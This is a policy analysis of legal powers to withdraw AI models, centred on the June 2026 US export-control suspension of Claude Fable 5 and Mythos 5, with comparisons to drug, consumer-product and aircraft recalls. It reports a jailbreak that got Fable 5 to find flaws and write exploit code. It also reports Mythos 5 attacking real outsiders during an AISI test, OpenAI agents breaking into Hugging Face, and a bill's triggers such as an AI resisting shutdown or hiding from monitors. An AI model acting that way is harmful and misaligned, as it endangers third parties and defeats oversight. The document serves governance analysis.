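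## Who can order a withdrawal, and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Notice periods, exemptions and staged withdrawals depend on a government with the legal power to order them. The European Union has written such a power into law, but the United States has not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export controls, which were designed for goods and technology leaving the country, and within hours every customer in the world had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

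### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. Where it is "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Based on the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, a case would probably go like this:

1. The Commission evaluates the model, under a separate article.
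2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests anything.
3. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise the Commission requests a measure, which can be as strong as a recall.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The article doesn't attach that condition to a withdrawal. Read literally, it requires better grounds for requesting a stronger filter than for requesting a recall. But the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall as necessary and appropriate without a similar finding, especially if a filter would have been enough.

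The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American order. Article 93 sets no deadlines and the dialogue is optional, so it's hard to predict how fast the Commission would act in an emergency.

### American powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose that requirement on a single company, immediately and without public consultation, by sending the company a confidential "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a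 deemed export.

On 2 June, ten days before BIS used one against an AI model, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory controls. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The order instead gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can volunteer to let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release.

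The executive order gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. However, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that declines to volunteer could therefore face an export ban.

A bill now in Congress would create a power specifically for shutting down AI systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The bill counts four kinds of event:

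- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

None of these would count if it happened during structured testing. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if five days passed without an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that a shutdown could later be reversed.

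The bill would cover only systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Assuming an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, $100 million pays for 40 million hours and about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5. If the rental price halved, the threshold would double to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the bill would no longer cover GPT-5 unless its development used much more compute than its final training run. So an old model could fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper, even as better tools made it more dangerous. The Secretary could prevent this through the yearly updates to the definitions that the bill provides for.

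Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Republican Nathaniel Moran and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If that fails, he will be well placed to try again in January as a member of the new Democratic majority's leadership.

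### From release to removal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself goes further, saying the government explicitly approved the deployment.

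On Thursday evening Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, warned officials that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning.

Axios reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access around 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's call.

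Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to the models, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer that already verified its customers' identities could have complied with the same letter and kept serving Americans.

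### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. But Anthropic says that the letter gave no specifics and that by that evening the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

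Officials and advisers gave fuller reasons in public. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Another concern was China. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

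In a related dispute a couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had removed its access without being threatened.

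A ban on foreign users is a reasonable response to the fear that a rival state will get hold of a model, but a poor one to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal. If the jailbreak was the real concern, the letter dealt with it only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official, quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's recklessness. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts fit the possibility that Anthropic kept the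 models running on Friday afternoon because it thought the warning was mistaken.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

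Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, agreed with the general point. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Her support is somewhat weaker evidence because Anthropic chose to show her the report. More than 80 security executives and specialists also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

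Anthropic has a strong case that the outputs Amazon obtained added little risk, because they gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government's best argument is that if one method of prompting got past Fable 5's filters, another might release much more. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

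That uncertainty could justify a short suspension. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that Fable 5 was worth $5 billion a year more to users than its nearest substitute, and that a catastrophe would cost $13 trillion. Losing the model for 18 days would cost about $250 million, so the suspension would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least about one in 50,000. A government that had just received an urgent warning from a major technology company might reasonably have thought the reduction was larger than that. But if attackers could get the same help from other models, the suspension removed almost no risk. The case for it weakened as testing continued, and after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

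Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. The company argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is true, but officials described a narrower rule, for models at or above Mythos's level whose developers don't respond seriously. Every frontier developer will eventually reach that level, so the rule would then depend mostly on what counts as a serious response.

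Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. A published test of how dangerous a jailbreak must be to justify such an order would have made the suspicion easier to settle, because outsiders could have checked whether Commerce applied it equally to everyone.

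### Is using a model an export?

Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad fits the ordinary meaning of an export. But Fable 5's customers never receive its weights; they send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch, because BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

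Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The law review compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

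Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's theory at least plausible and suggests another argument for it. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. This argument would cover dangerous answers but not ordinary ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. To block all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from ordinary ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

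Another difficulty is that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

These arguments make the letter's legal basis look weak wherever it covered more than the model's weights. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to settle the question. Anthropic had obeyed the order on the day it arrived, so the doubts about its legal basis did not make it less effective in the short run.

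The procedure behind the order was as limited as its legal basis. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for the evidence, and asked whether other models had the same ability, what would lead Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

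### What customers lost

Nobody seems to have published figures for customers' losses. They were probably modest for most, because Anthropic's other models kept working and few companies can have rebuilt their products around Fable 5 in the three days it had been available. But some had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that these automatic connections could fail, even at firms with no foreign staff. A company could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but might first have to check the change against its promises to customers, its own policies or its industry's rules.

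The law firm also advised clients to find every tool that might be calling the suspended models indirectly, such as through a cloud provider's managed service. Under the letter's terms, an American firm whose sales software passed a foreign employee's question to Fable 5 could itself have faced legal problems.

Customers who rented the model through a cloud platform also had to wait longer to get it back. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own website and developer platform, but said only that it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services "as quickly as possible".

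Security teams may have lost more than other users, because no other model matched Mythos 5 for their work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal also created uncertainty among American allies and hurt their cyber defences. The order could also have slowed the repair if applied strictly. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the model might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, since many of Anthropic's staff are foreign.

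The 18-day suspension also exposed a gap in contracts. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that agreements for online services typically give customers a credit for a short outage and may let them terminate after a very long one. A government suspension of two or three weeks falls between the two. The law firm suggests adding clauses for such suspensions that provide lower fees, help moving to another model and eventually a right to terminate.

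### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", and allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before the filtered one. This order made sense if the main worry was who had the model, because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

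Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgement applies to the old safeguards too, it supports Anthropic's claim that they were already adequate.

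The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would handle a new one. The filter also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more. If, for example, it wrongly stopped one extra coding request in 100, and one request in 100,000 used Amazon's technique, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every one it was built to catch.

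When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic's software passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found, according to the company's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, a malicious user may get much the same answer. This fits Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak had added little risk, but it also means that the fix did little to reduce risk. The fix may mainly have given both sides a way to end the dispute.

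The Commerce letter of 30 June lists three commitments Anthropic made: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter defines no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

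The order also affected companies that had not received one. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a request from the government.

### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute came from the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's technique, using what has been made public:

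| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools, including weaker models | Very low, on Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear; the prompting was simple, but the flaws were minor |
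| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Unclear; CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says researchers at several other companies also jailbroke the model |

The result depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a simple, widely known jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0.1 for capability gain, 0.2 for breadth and 0.9 for each of the other two. The average is about 0.5, which looks moderately serious, but the product is less than 0.02. Multiplying seems more accurate, because how easily people can find a technique hardly matters if it gives them nothing they lacked.

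Like other measures of added risk, the score for capability gain falls as rival models improve, so a government should also score each jailbreak against a fixed baseline.

Scores would be most useful if each level had a known consequence. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to disable power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't say what score should lead to a suspension, the question on which it and the government disagreed in June. The criteria also cover only what users do to a model, so they don't cover cases like the UK institute's test in July, when Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders without having been jailbroken.

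### Could these powers enforce a compute cap?

The June order was not based on training compute. Lutnick named two models and cited a danger from foreign military intelligence, and no published account suggests that anyone asked how many FLOP their training had used. Outside estimates put both models above every proposed compute cap, but Commerce could have sent the same letter about a much smaller model with similar abilities.

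None of these powers is well suited to withdrawing models for being above a cap. Export controls apply to foreigners, so a developer that checked nationality could keep serving domestic users. The European Commission would have to argue that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, and the AI Act allows companies to train and sell models above its own compute threshold.

The Kill Switch Act uses the cost of computing only to decide which systems it covers, and an order would still require an incident. The bill might not have applied to the cases its sponsors cite in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Those cases are the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly", and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Fable 5 case probably wouldn't count as a covered incident, because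 Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak but nobody reported any harm from it. The bill also excludes structured tests, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside one.

Another obstacle is the bill's revenue test, which covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 was three days old when it was suspended and had earned nothing in 2025. Unless the government counted all Claude models as one technology, a new model could be exempt in its first months, when people know least about it.

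States would therefore need new domestic laws before they could withdraw models under a treaty solely for exceeding a compute cap. Those laws would also have to deal with models that developers can't bring into compliance. The government's complaint in June was about a safeguard, so Anthropic got Fable 5 back by improving that safeguard. But a developer can't change how much compute went into a finished model, so if its model were withdrawn for exceeding a cap, it could only wait for states to raise the cap or grant an exception.

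It would also be hard to suspend a whole group of models as quickly as in June. Commerce needed one letter to one company, which ran both models on servers it controlled or could cut off. Removing dozens of models would take orders to developers in several countries, some of whose governments might not cooperate, and no order could recall the open-weight models. Customers would also lose the substitutes that most Fable 5 users had. The ease of the June suspension is therefore better evidence about withdrawing one closed model than about withdrawing every model above a cap.

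## How drug and product regulators decide on withdrawal

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, no American law or policy stated how dangerous a model had to be before the government could remove it. Laws on medicines and consumer products have set such standards for decades. They specify what evidence an agency needs, who has to supply it and how quickly the agency can act in an emergency.

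### American drugs

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the maker has to show that the drug is safe to get that approval. Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), in the Social Security Administration's compilation, requires the government to withdraw approval if it finds any of the following:

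1. Experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe under its approved conditions of use.
2. New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
3. In the light of new information, there is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works.
4. The application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

(There is also a ground for missing patent paperwork.)

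The FDA has to prove the danger if it withdraws a drug as unsafe, but it can also withdraw a drug as no longer shown to be safe. For that, it needs only new evidence that raises serious doubt about the drug's safety, and the maker must then prove that the drug is still safe. The new evidence can come from patients' experience or from a kind of test that nobody thought applicable when the FDA approved the drug.

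Benefits count in judging whether a drug is safe, although the wording on safety doesn't mention them. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) that a drug is unsafe if the possible benefit doesn't offset its potential to kill or injure. A cancer drug can therefore be "safe" despite side effects that would be unacceptable in a cough syrup.

Before an ordinary withdrawal, the maker gets notice and the chance of a hearing, which can take years. In October 2000 the FDA proposed to withdraw enrofloxacin, an antibiotic for poultry, because it was breeding resistant bacteria that infected people. The withdrawal took effect in September 2005. (The FDA used a parallel section of the law for animal drugs.)

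The law therefore gives the health secretary a separate emergency power to suspend approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary cannot delegate that decision. The hearing comes afterwards, and the FDA's rule, in eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, entitles the maker to an expedited one.

*General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (eCFR, 2026) defines a hazard as imminent if it should be corrected immediately to prevent injury and should not continue during a hearing. The FDA considers how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be, and it can find a hazard imminent before anyone has been hurt. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act now in Congress would let the government act only after an incident.

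### European medicines

Article 116 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes benefits part of the test for withdrawing a medicine. Authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's authorisation if they conclude that it is harmful, that it doesn't work, that its risk-benefit balance is unfavourable or that its composition is not as declared. Varying the authorisation is the milder option and could mean limiting the medicine to patients who have no alternative. If the danger is urgent, a member state can suspend a medicine on its own territory until there is a final decision.

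The authority has to make the case, but it doesn't need certainty. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about appetite suppressants, the EU's Court of First Instance held that solid evidence is enough if it raises reasonable doubt about a medicine's safety or efficacy. The court still annulled the withdrawals, partly because there were no new data on the drugs. Only the criterion for judging them had changed. (A higher court later upheld the result on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act.)

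By that reasoning, a compute cap does not justify withdrawing a model that exceeds it, because the cap changes the rule without adding any new information about the model.

The EU has just replaced this directive. The new law enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The proposal quoted in the Council of the EU's *Comments from the Delegations* (2025) kept the same benefit-risk test. In a March 2026 draft, the Council of the EU applied the new rules to medicines already on the market but allowed them five more years under the old labelling requirements. A compute treaty could similarly apply new safety duties to existing models after an adjustment period.

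### American consumer products

Most consumer products need no approval before sale, so the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has to find the dangerous ones afterwards. *Substantial product hazards*, a law published on govinfo, defines a "substantial product hazard" as a violation of a safety rule or a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A defect can qualify because it is severe or because the company has sold many defective products. The Commission must normally offer a hearing before it orders a company to stop sales, warn the public, or repair, replace or refund the product.

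A product is "imminently hazardous" if it presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The Commission can then ask a federal court directly to order a recall, according to the text of the law on govinfo. The Commission therefore has to persuade a judge first, while the health secretary can suspend a drug and defend the decision later.

Neither power requires the Commission to compare the costs and benefits of its order. It considers a product's usefulness earlier, when it decides whether the product has a defect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) explains that a knife's sharp blade can injure people but is not a defect, because the knife would be useless without it. A kite made of conductive material is defective if it can reach power lines, even though the material makes it prettier.

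Like a knife's sharpness, a model's ability to find software flaws is hard to call a defect, because defenders need the same ability that attackers misuse. Mythos 5's unrequested attack on a software project in July is much easier to call a defect, since no customer benefits from it.

| Power | What the government must show | What the maker must show | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug, ordinary withdrawal | New evidence that raises serious doubt about safety | That the drug is still safe | Yes, in judging what is "safe" |
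| US drug, imminent hazard | A danger too urgent to wait for a hearing | Nothing before the suspension | Yes, in practice |
| EU medicine | Harm, lack of effect or an unfavourable balance | Regular reports on benefits and risks | Yes, expressly |
| US consumer product, substantial hazard | A defect or broken rule that creates a substantial risk | Nothing, but it must report dangers | Yes, in deciding what is a defect |
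| US consumer product, imminent hazard | To a court, an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious harm | Nothing | Only through the word "unreasonable" |

### Phenformin: the emergency power

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but it could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. About a third of a million Americans were taking the drug in 1977. Estimates ranged from 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year per 1,000 users, which implies roughly 40 to 670 deaths a year.

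The FDA had already begun an ordinary withdrawal when, in July 1977, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, declared an imminent hazard. For decades this was the only time anyone had used the power. Califano considered five things:

- how severe the harm would be while the ordinary proceedings went on;
- how likely it was during that time;
- what would happen to patients who lost the drug;
- whether the proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway;
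- whether something milder would protect the public.

Opponents of the order sued, and a federal court upheld it in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977).

The suspension took effect only after 90 days, so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. If everyone had kept taking phenformin until the last day, that delay would have led to between 10 and 165 deaths. But the ordinary proceedings didn't end until November 1978, so the emergency order still removed the drug about a year earlier.

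The highest estimate of the risk was sixteen times the lowest. Califano could act without settling which was right because most patients had other treatments, so even the lowest estimated risk was too high for them. A regulator could reason the same way about an AI model with good substitutes.

### Vioxx: a maker withdraws its own drug

Vioxx was a painkiller from the American company Merck. In a trial of about 8,000 people published in 2000, 0.4% of Vioxx users had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting people's hearts, in which case Vioxx could be harmless.

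A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes or similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo, where a patient-year is one person taking the treatment for one year. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an order from any government.

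The difference is one extra event for about every 140 people who took Vioxx for a year. Around 2 million people were taking the drug when Merck withdrew it, so at the trial's average rate it would have caused about 14,000 extra events a year.

The first trial left room for doubt because it compared Vioxx with another active drug. Comparing an AI model only with its rivals leaves the same doubt, so a government that wants to avoid four years of argument should choose the baseline before it sees the results.

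Regulators' advisers can disagree even when they have good data. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The advisers knew the drug's risk as measured in a randomised trial, and no regulator will have a measurement like that for an AI catastrophe.

### Tysabri: return under restrictions

Tysabri treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. Doctors then found a third case.

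The makers traced people who had recently taken the drug in trials, and specialists examined about 3,100 of them and found no more cases. They estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 over about 18 months of treatment, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

Tysabri also worked very well. In its main trial, patients on the drug averaged 0.23 relapses a year, compared with 0.73 on a placebo. A thousand patients would avoid about 500 relapses a year and suffer about 0.7 cases of PML, or one case for every 750 relapses prevented. PML is far worse than a relapse, but many patients thought the benefit was worth the risk.

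The FDA let Tysabri return in June 2006 under a restricted programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and only registered centres could give it. Each patient had to enrol and accept the risk, and doctors had to check patients for signs of PML at set intervals.

By 2012, researchers could use a blood test and a patient's treatment history to distinguish patients whose risk was about 0.1 in 1,000 from those whose risk was about 11 in 1,000. A permanent withdrawal would have denied the drug to both groups.

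### The Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes

A rare aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people at once, most of whom have no control over the plane. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave wrong readings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the fault. Its engineers then estimated that without a fix, a full fleet of MAX aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

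China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash. European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite data that linked the two crashes.

The two crashes were strong evidence against the MAX, despite the small sample. The plane had made fewer than a million flights. If it had been as safe as older jets, with perhaps one fatal crash in five million flights, the chance of two or more fatal crashes by then would have been below 2%. Investigators also had a plausible mechanism for both crashes.

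A known mechanism could similarly justify action on an AI model after very few incidents. AISI tried to find one in Mythos 5 by repeating the moment of the attack with different information. These experiments are much less conclusive than a faulty sensor reading, because nobody can trace the model's behaviour to a single part and replace it.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors and stop it from pushing the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to train pilots in simulators and test each aircraft before it carried passengers.

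The MAX also shows the risk of leaving a product in service because a repair is on the way. Within weeks of the first crash, the FAA had an estimate of the danger and a planned fix, but the second crash came before the fix was ready.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The duty to report is the easiest rule to copy. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it has information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion that its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission tells companies not to wait until someone gets hurt, and counts test results and experts' reports as relevant information.

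The EU requires developers to report serious incidents involving the riskiest models. A rule like the American one would also cover dangers that haven't yet caused an incident, such as a model that attacks outsiders during a test or a safety filter that a developer finds switched off.

The FDA may withdraw a drug if its maker repeatedly fails to make required reports or refuses access to its records, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous. A similar rule would suit AI well because it would stop developers from gaining by withholding evidence.

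An emergency test for AI could copy Califano's five considerations. In June 2026, those considerations would have required the Commerce Department to consider whether a better filter would be enough and what users would lose without Fable 5. The department might still have suspended the model for a few days, but a hearing soon afterwards would have given Anthropic a formal chance to present its evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws.

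Restricted distribution has had supporters in AI policy for several years. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described how a developer could respond to a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, by blocking particular users, limiting their use, removing some of the model's functions or shutting it down completely. They drew on incident response in other industries, especially cybersecurity, and recommended that developers keep control over access, set up teams for this work and agree with customers in advance that such restrictions may happen.

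Access to Mythos 5 already resembles TOUCH, because Anthropic chooses which organisations can use it. TOUCH also required regular follow-up, through which doctors learned which patients were most at risk. An AI programme could require each approved customer to report attacks on outsiders or attempts to get past safeguards, and the developer to publish how often each happens.

Selecting users would be harder than selecting patients, though, because criminals have a strong reason to pose as security researchers, whereas patients who hide a medical condition from a doctor mainly endanger themselves.

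Tysabri and the MAX both returned under conditions that anyone could check. Fable 5 returned with a new filter, but the government never published what the filter had to achieve. Publishing such requirements in advance would help customers plan and make it harder for a government to prolong a suspension for unrelated reasons.

### The drug test applied to Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is a useful test case because there is substantial evidence from after its release. If the outside estimate of its training compute is right, it is probably above the cap in every proposal. No agency approved it, so the exercise has to treat Anthropic's June 2026 system card as the approved application and defensive security work by invited customers as the approved use.

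1. **Is there new evidence?** Yes. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted against real outsiders in nine of 43 runs, by Anthropic's count.
2. **Does it concern the approved use?** Mostly. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, but it gave the model hacking tasks of a kind that security teams might also give it.
3. **Does it raise serious doubt about safety?** Yes. Anthropic itself later raised its rating of the model's alignment risk from "very low" to "low".
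4. **Can Anthropic show that the model is still safe, given its benefits?** The test stalls here.

A drug maker would answer the last question with a rate of injury per patient-year. Nobody has published how many long hacking tasks Mythos 5's customers run, or how often the model attacks outsiders during them. If customers ran 10,000 such tasks a year and the model misbehaved as often as in AISI's test, there would be about 2,100 incidents a year, or 21 if it misbehaved a hundredth as often.

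Even an accurate count of small incidents can't show how likely a large one is, which matters most. AISI found no harm from the attacks in July, and most future attacks would probably fail too, but one that put malicious code in a widely used program could reach millions of computers.

The result then depends on the burden of proof, because whichever side had to prove its case would probably fail.

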